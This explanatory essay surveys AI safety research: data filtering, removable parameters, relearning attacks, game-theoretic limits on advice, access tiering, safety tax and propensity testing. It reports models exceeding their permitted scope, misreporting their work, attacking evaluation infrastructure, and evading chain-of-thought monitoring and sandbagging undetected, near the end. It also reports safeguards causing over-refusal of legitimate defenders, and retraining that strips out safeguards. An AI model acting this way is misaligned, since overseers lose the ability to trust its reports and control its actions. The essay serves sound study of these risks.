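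In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. A "medium" model trained on the filtered data scored 30.8% on questions related to such weapons, compared with 33.7% without the filter, and showed no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over chance. Because that lead was so small, the experiment is a poor test of what a filter could remove from a model that would otherwise answer these questions well.

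The Anthropic team also found that a classifier that does better in tests doesn't always filter better. A large language model given written instructions did best at classifying their artificial test documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the artificial ones.

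Deleting whole documents also removes useful text. An article on farming may contain one sentence about an infection, and the filter must either delete the article or keep the sentence. If it keeps many such sentences, a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English documents.

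They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the most thorough version, they substituted a blank for every token their classifier labeled medical. Models with 1.8 billion parameters then scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other sciences or outside science.

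On medical text, the largest filtered model predicted about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford deleted whole documents instead, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be harder to control, because it may not recognise what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on text with blanks refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. All the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer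 could not easily make them refuse questions about infectious diseases but answer those about neurology.

Some companies already filter their data. OpenAI said it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of a model whose parameters it published (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). But Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well their filters work.

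### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one classifier caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A higher threshold for flagging documents would keep more of the useful text, but also more of the dangerous text.

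*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that tolerates such mistakes better. Training normally computes an adjustment to every parameter for each piece of text. Gradient routing lets the developer choose which adjustments to apply, so that text on a given subject changes only certain parameters.

Shilov and colleagues improved this method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. In each of the model's blocks, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

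- Articles labelled as biology changed only the parameters set aside.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the model ran with those parameters switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles could change every parameter, as in ordinary training.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. At any given level of general performance, the model then did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5 or 6% more computing power than an unfiltered model to reach the same general performance.

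The method works even when many labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they switched off the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The likely reason is that labelled text trains the reserved parameters to predict Spanish early on, so the model already uses them for Spanish and unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts them too.

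In a larger study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters that had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. The versions tested performed about the same as models trained separately on filtered data, both on the subjects they kept and on those they lost.

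Roland and colleagues measured how much of the capability remained by finding the point in the unfiltered model's training at which it predicted the subject equally well. When half of the training data had no labels, their modular model matched the unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training, and a filtered model matched it at 85%. The modules therefore removed much more of the capability than the filter did, but neither came close to removing all of it.

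These figures can't be compared directly with Rathi and Radford's one seven-thousandth, which looks far more impressive, because the two studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford removed the non-medical words from their test text, while Roland and colleagues used whole papers. Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing any virology. For the same reason, a small model trained on children's stories, with those about deadlines removed, predicted stories about deadlines as well as a model trained on all the stories did after 65% of its training.

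Both studies found that removal becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. If so, a filter takes more away from a larger model. But Roland and colleagues trained their two largest sizes only once each, and the leading commercial models are much larger.

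### How easily the knowledge comes back

Someone with access to a model's parameters can train it further on the missing subject. How much text it takes to relearn the subject indicates whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model.

| How the model lost its biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
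|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Removable parameters | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, the unlearning method in the table, trains a finished model to scramble its internal representation of text on the chosen subject. The unfiltered model's training data contained about 137 million biology tokens. The model with removable parameters needed two thirds of that amount to recover, while the unlearned model needed less than a tenth. This suggests that the unlearned model still contained most of the knowledge.

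Unlearning was also fragile in other experiments, but the advantage of the alternatives varied. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing their token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, but undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as many. Roland and colleagues tested a different unlearning method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the subject. Retraining on about half a million tokens reversed most of its effect.

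O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models much more extensively, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text on the missing biology. Filtering held up more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards failed after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company could accidentally disable it by adapting the model to its own documents.

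Still, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably do thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. Their benchmark questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to collect.

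A filtered model can sometimes answer questions about the omitted material without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. As with the prompts discussed earlier, a user who already has the right passage gains only what the model can do with it. A model that can search the web may find the passage itself, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can search the web too.

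A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from using the passages they were given. It therefore works well with filtering, which resists retraining. But when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models and also gave them the passages, every defence failed. These methods make the harmful result harder to get, but they don't make the model incapable of producing it.

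### Facts and skills

How long a filter stays useful depends partly on whether a model can work out the missing knowledge from what remains. (The next two examples are reasoned out here, not taken from these studies.) Suppose a developer deletes every statement that 7 × 8 is 56. A model that can add will still get the answer by adding seven eights. Now suppose the developer deletes every mention of a stranger's ten-digit telephone number. If the digits are random and nothing else in the data depends on them, reasoning can't give the model better than a one in ten billion chance per guess.

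Dangerous knowledge probably includes both kinds. The result of an unusual laboratory measurement may be like the telephone number, while a consequence of textbook chemistry is like the product. As models get better at reasoning, they can reconstruct more of these consequences. To prevent this, a filter would also have to remove the textbook principles, which chemists and doctors need. A system that could run experiments might even recover the missing measurements by repeating them. These studies tested models' knowledge but not how well a strong reasoner could fill the gaps in it.

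Skills are harder to leave out than facts because there is often no separate set of texts that teaches them. In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, each removable subject made up about 0.25% of the training data, so a filter could delete it without losing much of the data. But a model can learn to follow what a program does from almost any program it reads, so deleting all the text that teaches this skill would mean deleting most of the code. The same skill helps the model write, repair and attack software.

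The Lisp module shows that developers can separate a skill that has its own notation. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting Lisp but left it able to predict other programming languages. However, a person who can program can learn Lisp fairly quickly from a manual, because most of the skill is common to all languages. A capable model may likewise need only a manual in its prompt to learn Lisp.

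Removing the cybersecurity module is the closest these experiments come to removing the skills behind the FFmpeg and Firefox attacks. Roland and colleagues trained the module on security research papers and left general code in the core of the model. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, but did not test whether it could find or exploit flaws. A model could lose the vocabulary of security research and still detect that a program writes outside its memory.

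A proper test would need a model that can already exploit flaws. Researchers could train it with and without a removable security module, then compare how well the versions exploit flaws and do ordinary programming. If both abilities fell together, they would be hard to separate, at least by this method. Roland and colleagues accept that when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, a clean separation may be impossible by any method.

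Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows more than how it tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still bring out the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being abusive, or agreeing to a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge. A model can insult people with words it learned from harmless text, but it can't easily produce a laboratory result it has never seen.

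Rathi and Radford separated medicine from biology, and Shilov and colleagues separated biology from the rest of Wikipedia. Both teams removed a whole subject, including everything useful in it. A model without medical knowledge can't help a doctor with medicine, even if it's as good as ever at physics. The experiments show that developers can often remove one subject with little loss in others, but not that anyone can remove the harmful uses of a subject and keep the beneficial ones.

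### When two safe systems are unsafe together

Even if a developer removes a harmful capability from every system, people may get it back by combining systems. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which gives an agent a new capability once it has all of certain others. Applying the rules to the agent's initial capabilities until they add nothing new gives everything the agent can reach. The agent is safe if that set contains no forbidden capability.

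Spera's smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

1. The first agent has only u₁. The rule also needs u₂, so the agent can reach nothing new and is safe.
2. The second agent has only u₂. The rule also needs u₁, so this agent is safe too.
3. Together they have u₁ and u₂. The rule now applies and produces f, so the pair is unsafe.

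The example needs a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, anything the pair could reach would follow from a capability that one of the agents already had, so that agent could have reached it alone.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot knows which medicines are dangerous together, and a separate records system can look up what any customer takes. Neither can tell a murderer which medicine would harm a particular person, but the two together can. A pharmacist needs exactly the same answer to avoid prescribing that medicine. If the pharmacy keeps the two systems apart to stop the murderer, it also loses the safety check. (The pharmacy example is a derivation, not Spera's.)

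Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians have long known that facts together can have consequences that none has alone, and attackers have long combined harmless-looking permissions to take over computers. Spera claims that developers of AI agents can't establish that a system is safe by checking its parts one at a time. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often such steps are dangerous.

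If the list of rules is complete, a computer can quickly work out which capabilities a group of agents can reach. But nobody has a complete list of the ways abilities combine to cause harm, and one missing rule can make an unsafe pair look safe. The framework also treats each capability as present or absent, whereas the filtering experiments mostly made abilities weaker or harder to recover. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, has a provisional patent on the method.

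Within this framework, removing capabilities from a safe agent never makes it unsafe. That holds for deliberate misuse but not for accidents. If the pharmacy removes all knowledge of drug interactions from its chatbot, nobody can use it to find a dangerous pair of medicines, but a customer who asks whether two medicines are safe together may get a confident wrong answer.

The framework also suggests a way to make systems safe while losing less useful capability. Since f needs both u₁ and u₂, a developer can prevent it by removing whichever one the task doesn't need. A chatbot that writes leaflets about medicines has to know how they interact but doesn't need customers' records. A system that renews prescriptions needs the records but may not need to answer questions about poisons.

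Developers can apply the same reasoning to properties broader than knowledge. To carry out a complicated harmful plan by itself, a system needs enough intelligence to devise the plan, enough generality to handle every part of it, and enough autonomy to act without approval. Many tasks don't need all three, so developers can limit the ones a task doesn't need with little loss of usefulness. AlphaFold is extremely good at one problem and has almost no generality or autonomy. An AI research assistant may need to be intelligent and general, but a person can still approve each experiment.

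Limiting a system's autonomy reduces its usefulness more on long projects that run into unexpected obstacles, as with Drexler's separate services. Limiting autonomy also does little to stop a user who is willing to carry out the system's plan themselves.

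## Can a system help its users without helping some of them do harm?

When a model keeps a harmful capability, its developer can still try to limit the benefits to the right people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two requests to Anthropic's chatbot Claude Opus 5.5. When a user asked how to make a coworker unhappy, Claude refused. When the user claimed to suspect a coworker of planning this and asked which strategies to expect, Claude listed several, including interrupting people and correcting them in public. A bully can get the same list by sending the second request.

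Perhaps some other answer would help the target without helping the bully. Mattsson and colleagues study this possibility with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. In their models, an AI advises a defender and an attacker. The AI can't tell them apart, so both can read all of its advice.

### Working out the other side's strategy

In the first model, the defender and the attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, while the AI has enough to find them.

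Suppose a pharmacy chain has one guard and three places to protect. (This example is not from the paper.) The warehouse holds drugs worth £3,000, the shop £1,000 and a kiosk £500. Each night a thief goes to one of them. He gets nothing if the guard is there and takes everything if she isn't. If she always watched the warehouse, he would rob the shop, so the chain should choose her post at random. Its maximin strategy, which minimizes its worst-case average loss, is to put her in the warehouse with probability 3/4 and in the shop with probability 1/4. The chain then loses £750 a night on average if the thief goes to the warehouse or the shop, and £500 if he goes to the kiosk.

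If the AI publishes this strategy, the thief can work out his own in two steps:

1. He calculates that the warehouse and the shop would each bring him £750 on average and the kiosk only £500, so he drops the kiosk.
2. He goes to the warehouse with a probability q that makes the guard's two posts equally good for the chain. The chain loses £1,000 × (1 − q) when she is in the warehouse and £3,000 × q when she is in the shop. These are equal when q is 1/4.

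This is the thief's minimax strategy, which brings him at least £750 a night on average wherever the guard goes.

In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones are worth using. Anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily identify those options, and then only has to solve a set of linear equations. Lemma 1 in the paper proves this for every generic zero-sum game. A game is generic if a player who mixes k options never leaves the opponent with more than k equally good replies. Almost all games are generic, because tiny random changes to the payoffs make any game generic with probability 1.

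The lemma states that finding the attacker's strategy is P-hard without the defender's strategy, but is in a class called DET when that strategy is given. P-hard means at least as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Problems in DET reduce to calculating a determinant, which many processors working in parallel can do very quickly. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that some problems in P can't be solved this quickly in parallel.

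Theorem 2 follows from the lemma. It states that three conditions can't all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to compute her maximin strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the AI gives the attacker too little information to compute his minimax strategy.
- **No situational awareness.** The AI gives both of them the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it.

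The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem in DET and every problem the defender can solve. If the defender can always get her strategy from the advice, the attacker can get it too, and by Lemma 1 he can then compute his own strategy.

Any two of the conditions can be met together, as long as the attacker can't solve every game without help. The AI can meet two of them by telling the defender privately, telling everybody, or telling nobody.

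The gap between DET and P matters little in practice, because an ordinary computer can solve quite large zero-sum games. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game with a much wider gap. A defender divides resources of different strengths between two sites, and an attacker with half her total strength picks one site. His best strategy depends on whether she can give both sites equal strength. If her resources have strengths 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, she can, since 3 + 2 = 5, and he should attack the first site two thirds of the time. She can't with 3, 3, 3 and 1, and he should then attack each site half the time. For long lists of large numbers, nobody knows a method that always determines quickly whether an equal division exists. But anyone can check a division by adding up the strengths at each site, so advice that shows the defender how to divide her resources also settles the question for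 the attacker.

### How much the attacker gains

Theorem 2 defines the harm as the attacker's ability to compute his best strategy, not as the defender's loss. (This objection is a derivation, not a published reply.) A maximin strategy guarantees its result against every opponent, including one who has read it. So if the pharmacy chain follows the advice, it loses at most £750 a night on average. The thief gains at most £250 a night by reading the advice, and only if he would otherwise have gone to the kiosk. If the chain had no advice and always guarded the warehouse, it would lose £1,000 a night to any thief who noticed.

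In the game with two sites, both sites give the attacker the same average result when the defender follows the advice, so his better strategy helps him only against a defender who doesn't follow it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that public advice leaves defenders worse off, or even that it helps attackers as much as defenders.

The theorem's other assumptions limit what it can show about chatbots. It covers zero-sum games, in which the attacker cares only about hurting the defender. Mattsson and colleagues don't think most real conflicts are like this, but chose such games because "helpful" and "harmful" have precise meanings in them. They also assume the attacker is at least as able as the defender, but a bank with a skilled security team may be able to use advice that a lone criminal can't follow. The third condition rules out encrypted advice, which a defender with a secret key could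 receive.

The proof doesn't depend on neural networks, and its conclusion also holds for a human consultant who publishes all her advice. Any trade-off here comes from the audience, not from what the adviser's architecture can approximate.

### Facts that only one side can use

In the second model, the players have no limits on computation, but only the AI knows some fact about the world. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both search the same place, they split the payoff equally whether or not they find the treasure, so each gets 1/2.

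- Without advice, the players are in the same position, so each gets 1/2 on average.
- If only the defender learns where the treasure is, she always goes there. The attacker joins her half the time, so she gets 1/2 in half the cases and 1 in the others, an average of 3/4. He gets 1/4.
- If both learn where it is, both go there and each gets 1/2.

Public advice is useless to the defender here, although private advice would raise her payoff by half.

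In other games, the AI can help her by publishing only some of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states, A, B, C and D. In A and B, only the defender's choice affects the result, and she wins if she knows which state it is. In C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, and he wins if he knows. The AI can announce A or B when it occurs and otherwise reveal only that the state is C or D. The defender's average payoffs are then:

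| State | No advice | AI reveals every state | AI reveals only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C or D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Partial disclosure gives the defender 3/4, as much as she would get if the AI told her everything privately. To do this, the AI has to know which side can use each fact. Even then, finding the best public message can be intractable. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard in a restricted class of security games.

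They also asked the chatbot for an answer that would help the worried coworker only if the worry was sincere. It replied that no answer could do this perfectly, then recommended keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. A bully can do little with this advice, but it may also help the target less than the list of tactics, which would make some of the tactics easier to recognise.

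Outside zero-sum games, an AI adviser that wants only to help a defender can leave her worse off than having no adviser. Suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without the AI, his best choice on average is a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. Now suppose the AI can publicly prove that she is strong. It does so whenever she is, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3. But when the AI says nothing, he concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would still get 2 if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

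Private advice can also backfire. In another of the paper's games, the attacker knows that the AI will inform the defender, so he changes his plan, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Distinguishing defenders from attackers therefore avoids the conflict in Theorem 2, but doesn't guarantee that advice will always help.

### Telling recipients apart

AI companies have begun to drop the third condition by finding out who is asking. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but a detector monitors its internal activations and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. After a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives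 direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. At its release in September 2026, these were certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Anthropic found that the safeguards reduce Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks to almost exactly that of Opus 4.8. The model still has the stronger capability, so the protection fails if someone gets past the safeguards, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible.

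The safeguards may also reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have the same weights, so the gap must come from the safeguards or from chance. The gap is roughly twice its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Fable 5.1 also uses the task as a clue to who is asking. It will look for flaws in a program's source code, but not in the compiled version that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This rule resembles the partial disclosure in the game with four states. But it works much less well for open-source software such as FFmpeg, because attackers can download the source code too.

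OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a plan to give them first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but the company would not name the organisations. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

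These restrictions also affect people who mean no harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models, and that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

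Vetting can also let attackers through. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would. But they point out that attackers could invent experiences, or behave well for several conversations first, if the advice was valuable enough. A model may also be too trusting. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A company that checks users itself doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement, but it does have to trust the people it vets to stay honest and keep their accounts secure. Its checks may also exclude a small clinic that has no connection to an AI company but needs protection as much as a large hospital does.

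### What safety training costs

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call any resulting loss of general ability the safety tax, or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which rules out a tax of zero by definition. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead define it as the drop in a model's average score on reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score didn't fall.

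Some of the measured losses in capability are very large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step. They trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusals, going through the set five times. One set of examples had brief, fixed reasoning before each refusal, and the other had long reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

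| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the brief refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. Training on the long refusals lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train a model first for reasoning and then for safety.

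Part of this loss may come from the style of the examples. A model that sees 1,000 cases of very short reasoning may learn to reason briefly about everything, including mathematics. The loss would then be a side effect of crude training rather than of refusing. Neither set contained ordinary reasoning problems, which might have helped the model keep its skills. The harm score also covers some minor matters, such as a request for a Spanish swear word.

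Results for two other models also suggest that how much capability a model loses depends on the method of safety training. After training on the long refusals, DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point on a set of difficult science questions, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the training examples, so they resembled DeepSeek32B's own way of reasoning. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

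Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Sun and colleagues instead calculate two adjustments to the parameters at each training step, one that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning.

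Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the adjustment (0, 1) improves reasoning while (2, −1) improves safety. The second number of the safety adjustment would undo some of the improvement in reasoning, so the method changes the adjustment to (2, 0), which keeps 89% of its length. But if the safety adjustment were (0, −1), directly opposed to the reasoning adjustment, the method would reduce it to (0, 0) and the model would learn no safety from that step. Sun and colleagues therefore also choose reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with safety. Their guarantee holds only approximately, for small training steps.

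They report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. If that result is right, the two directions can't be completely opposed in those models. This counts against Yao's claim that training for capability generally works against safety, at least at these scales and by these measures.

Other approaches also reportedly cause little loss of ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial text to a model's initial training data to improve its later behaviour, with an apparently marginal effect on general ability. According to the 2025 survey, however, earlier methods such as merging models reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

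Safety training can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Astra is also the more capable model, so safety and capability rose together between these two releases. The comparison can't show whether Astra would have been even more capable without its safety training, because the models differ in many other ways.

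### Relying on what a system tends to do

A surgeon knows how to kill a patient and has the opportunity every working day. Removing this ability would make the surgeon useless, because operating requires the same knowledge of anatomy and the same steady hand. Patients are safe mainly because of surgeons' propensities, in that surgeons almost never want to kill them. Colleagues, records and the law add some protection by making it hard to kill a patient unnoticed.

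A model could be safe in the same way even if its useful skills can't be separated from harmful ones. OpenAI tested this kind of safety after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets around them, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it wasn't avoiding the targets by failing or refusing every task.

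But how a model tends to behave in one kind of test may not carry over to another. In the AISI simulations mentioned earlier, Astra did worse than previous OpenAI models. And even if a model behaves well in every one of a million independent trials, its failure rate could still be about 3 in a million, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

There are also reasons to trust a model less than a surgeon with an equally good record. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will probably work on the others. Attackers can try thousands of inputs at little risk, whereas a surgeon would report the second or third request to kill someone. A capable model may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to include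 incriminating information there. Astra could also underperform without detection when testers told it to. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do, but because it has this ability, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of its tendencies.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had shown a propensity for unsafe behaviour in internal tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first, did not always report accurately what it had done, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

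Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, with less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that it is still hard to balance an agent's persistence against keeping it within its permitted scope.

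Persistence and obedience to limits conflict only when the task can't be finished within the limits. A surgeon who discovers a second problem during an operation may have to close the wound and ask for the patient's consent, even if operating at once would be quicker. A model that always stops in such cases will complete fewer of them. In every other case, a model could in principle be just as persistent while staying within its limits. It is difficult to train a model to push through ordinary obstacles but treat a missing permission differently, when both keep it from finishing the task.

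OpenAI's experience doesn't show how large the unavoidable part of this trade-off is. In the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and better at staying within its scope, while GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent but worse at staying within scope. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model. Meanwhile it has given up a more persistent product, although it didn't cite the model's skills themselves as the reason for shelving the release.
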